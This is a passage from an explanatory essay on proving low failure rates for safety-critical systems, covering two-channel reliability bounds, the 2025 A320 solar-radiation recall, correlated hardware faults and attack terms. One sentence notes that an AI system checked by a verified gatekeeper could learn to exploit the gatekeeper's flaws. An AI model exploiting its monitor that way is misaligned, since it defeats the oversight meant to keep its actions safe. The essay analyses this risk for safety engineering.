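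In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but these also need too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that the pair is this reliable takes as much testing as confirming it for a single program. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

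Their argument concerns software, and hardware reliability is partly easier to measure. A million accelerators would accumulate 3 billion device-hours in about four months, so large operators could measure very low average error rates. But they would have to recognise every silent error, and the result would be an average for the fleet. Testing a single chip, which may have a defect of its own, would still take 340,000 years.

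### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Some systems have two channels, either of which can bring them to a safe state. For example, a nuclear reactor might have a complex computer and a much simpler one that can each shut it down. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail is unsafe, because a situation that is difficult for one may also be difficult for the other.

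Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities when the second channel is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. Let a be the probability that the first channel, A, fails when the system needs it, which engineers can estimate by testing. Let b be the probability that the second channel, B, is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not change with the situation, so for given values of a and b the two events are independent, and

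P(system fails when needed) ≤ a × b.

If a is one in 10,000 and b is one in 1,000, the bound is one in 10 million. Confirming the value of a with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Confirming one in 10 million directly would take 30 million tests. Formal verification can help justify a low value of b.

Nobody knows a and b exactly, and dependence can return through the estimates. An engineer who has misunderstood what the system should do may be wrong about both channels. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three parameters are enough for a conservative bound. Suppose there is a probability C that a common mistake makes both channels useless, and that a and b describe the remaining cases. The bound becomes

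C + (1 − C) × a × b.

With a C of one in 100,000, the total is about one in 99,000, which is roughly 100 times worse than before.

The result suits a gatekeeper architecture, with a tested AI system as A and a small verified checker as B. But perfection here refers only to B's design, and the hardware B runs on can still fail. Suppose it fails with a probability of one in a million when the system needs B. If B has its own hardware and the failures are independent, the bound becomes a × (b + 10^−6), which is still about one in 10 million. If A and B share a processor and the same fault can disable both, the hardware failure probability is no longer multiplied by a, and the total becomes 10^−7 + 10^−6, or 11 times as high.

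In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but does so extremely rarely. This better describes a verified program on a real chip.

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse failures in which a channel acts when it should not, and apply the combined analysis to monitors of a kind proposed for aircraft. A hardware fault could cause such a failure by making a gatekeeper reject a safe plan. Even without a hardware fault, an AI system can weaken the argument by learning to exploit flaws in the gatekeeper. A will then fail more often when B is imperfect, and the value of *a* measured in ordinary tests will be too low.

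### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet and the autopilot stayed on, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

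Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers, which control pitch and roll, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). For most, the remedy was to return to an earlier version of the software.

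In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation on the day of the flight had been normal for that altitude. The largest radiation event in 20 years came later, on 11 November, when levels at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times normal. But cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time and can also flip bits. In slides from March 2026, *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, Dyer, Ryden and colleagues wrote that a cosmic ray "probably" caused the grounding.

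Official accounts are more cautious. The NTSB lists the investigation as ongoing and says Airbus identified a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the aircraft probably pitched down while control was switching between two of these computers. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, the replacement order that the European regulator EASA issued in July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. In a separate notice, EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update.

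If a particle did flip a bit, the case shows the difference between h and c. The space physicist Matthew Owens pointed out to Astronomy that new software cannot change how often particles hit a chip, and he presumed that the older version keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. If he is right, the update left h unchanged but raised c on thousands of aircraft at once. The A320 has five flight-control computers that check one another, so an estimate based only on the number of computers would not have reflected the change.

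In a similar accident in 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently after one of its three air-data units sent false readings. Investigators considered a radiation-induced bit flip possible but never established the cause. *Astronomy* reports that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours with that software, which suggests a rate of about 4 × 10^−8 per hour. With only one event, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10^−9 to 2 × 10^−7. Even a record this long cannot determine whether such upsets are about as rare as aviation's target for catastrophic failures or 200 times as common.

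### Where the numbers give out

All of these bounds need an upper limit on h, and the published rates for AI accelerators do not provide one. Any doubt about that limit also adds to the bound on the probability of failure. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that h is at most 10^−9, and knows nothing about h otherwise, can claim only that the probability of a hardware failure is at most about 1 percent. Better evidence about the chips would lower this bound, but a stronger proof about the software would not.

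Dependence between faults is harder to estimate because the data may not include the worst conditions. A proposed EASA memorandum on radiation, which Dyer and colleagues quote, covers only normal atmospheric levels, although a solar flare could raise them by a factor of 300 or more. Suppose that three computers each have a small probability r of an error in any given hour, and that a flare raises this to 300r for one hour in 100,000. The flare increases each computer's average error rate by only 0.3 percent. But it makes all three about 270 times as likely to fail in the same hour as they would be if the error rate were constant at that average, because 300³/100,000 is 270. This is true even if they fail independently during the flare.

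Faults within one chip can also be related. In a 1996 Saab experiment cited by Dyer and colleagues, a 4-megabit memory had an upset about every 200 flight hours, and 2 percent of the upsets affected several bits. If bits flipped independently, these would be far rarer.

Attacks add a further term to the bound:

P(V) ≤ δ + c × h + t,

where t is the probability that someone successfully causes a harmful fault. Fleet records cannot supply t, and GPUThor showed how quickly an estimate of it can become outdated. An operator can instead leave t out and state the bound on the condition that nobody hostile can run a program on the GPU. The remaining probability then applies only while that condition holds.
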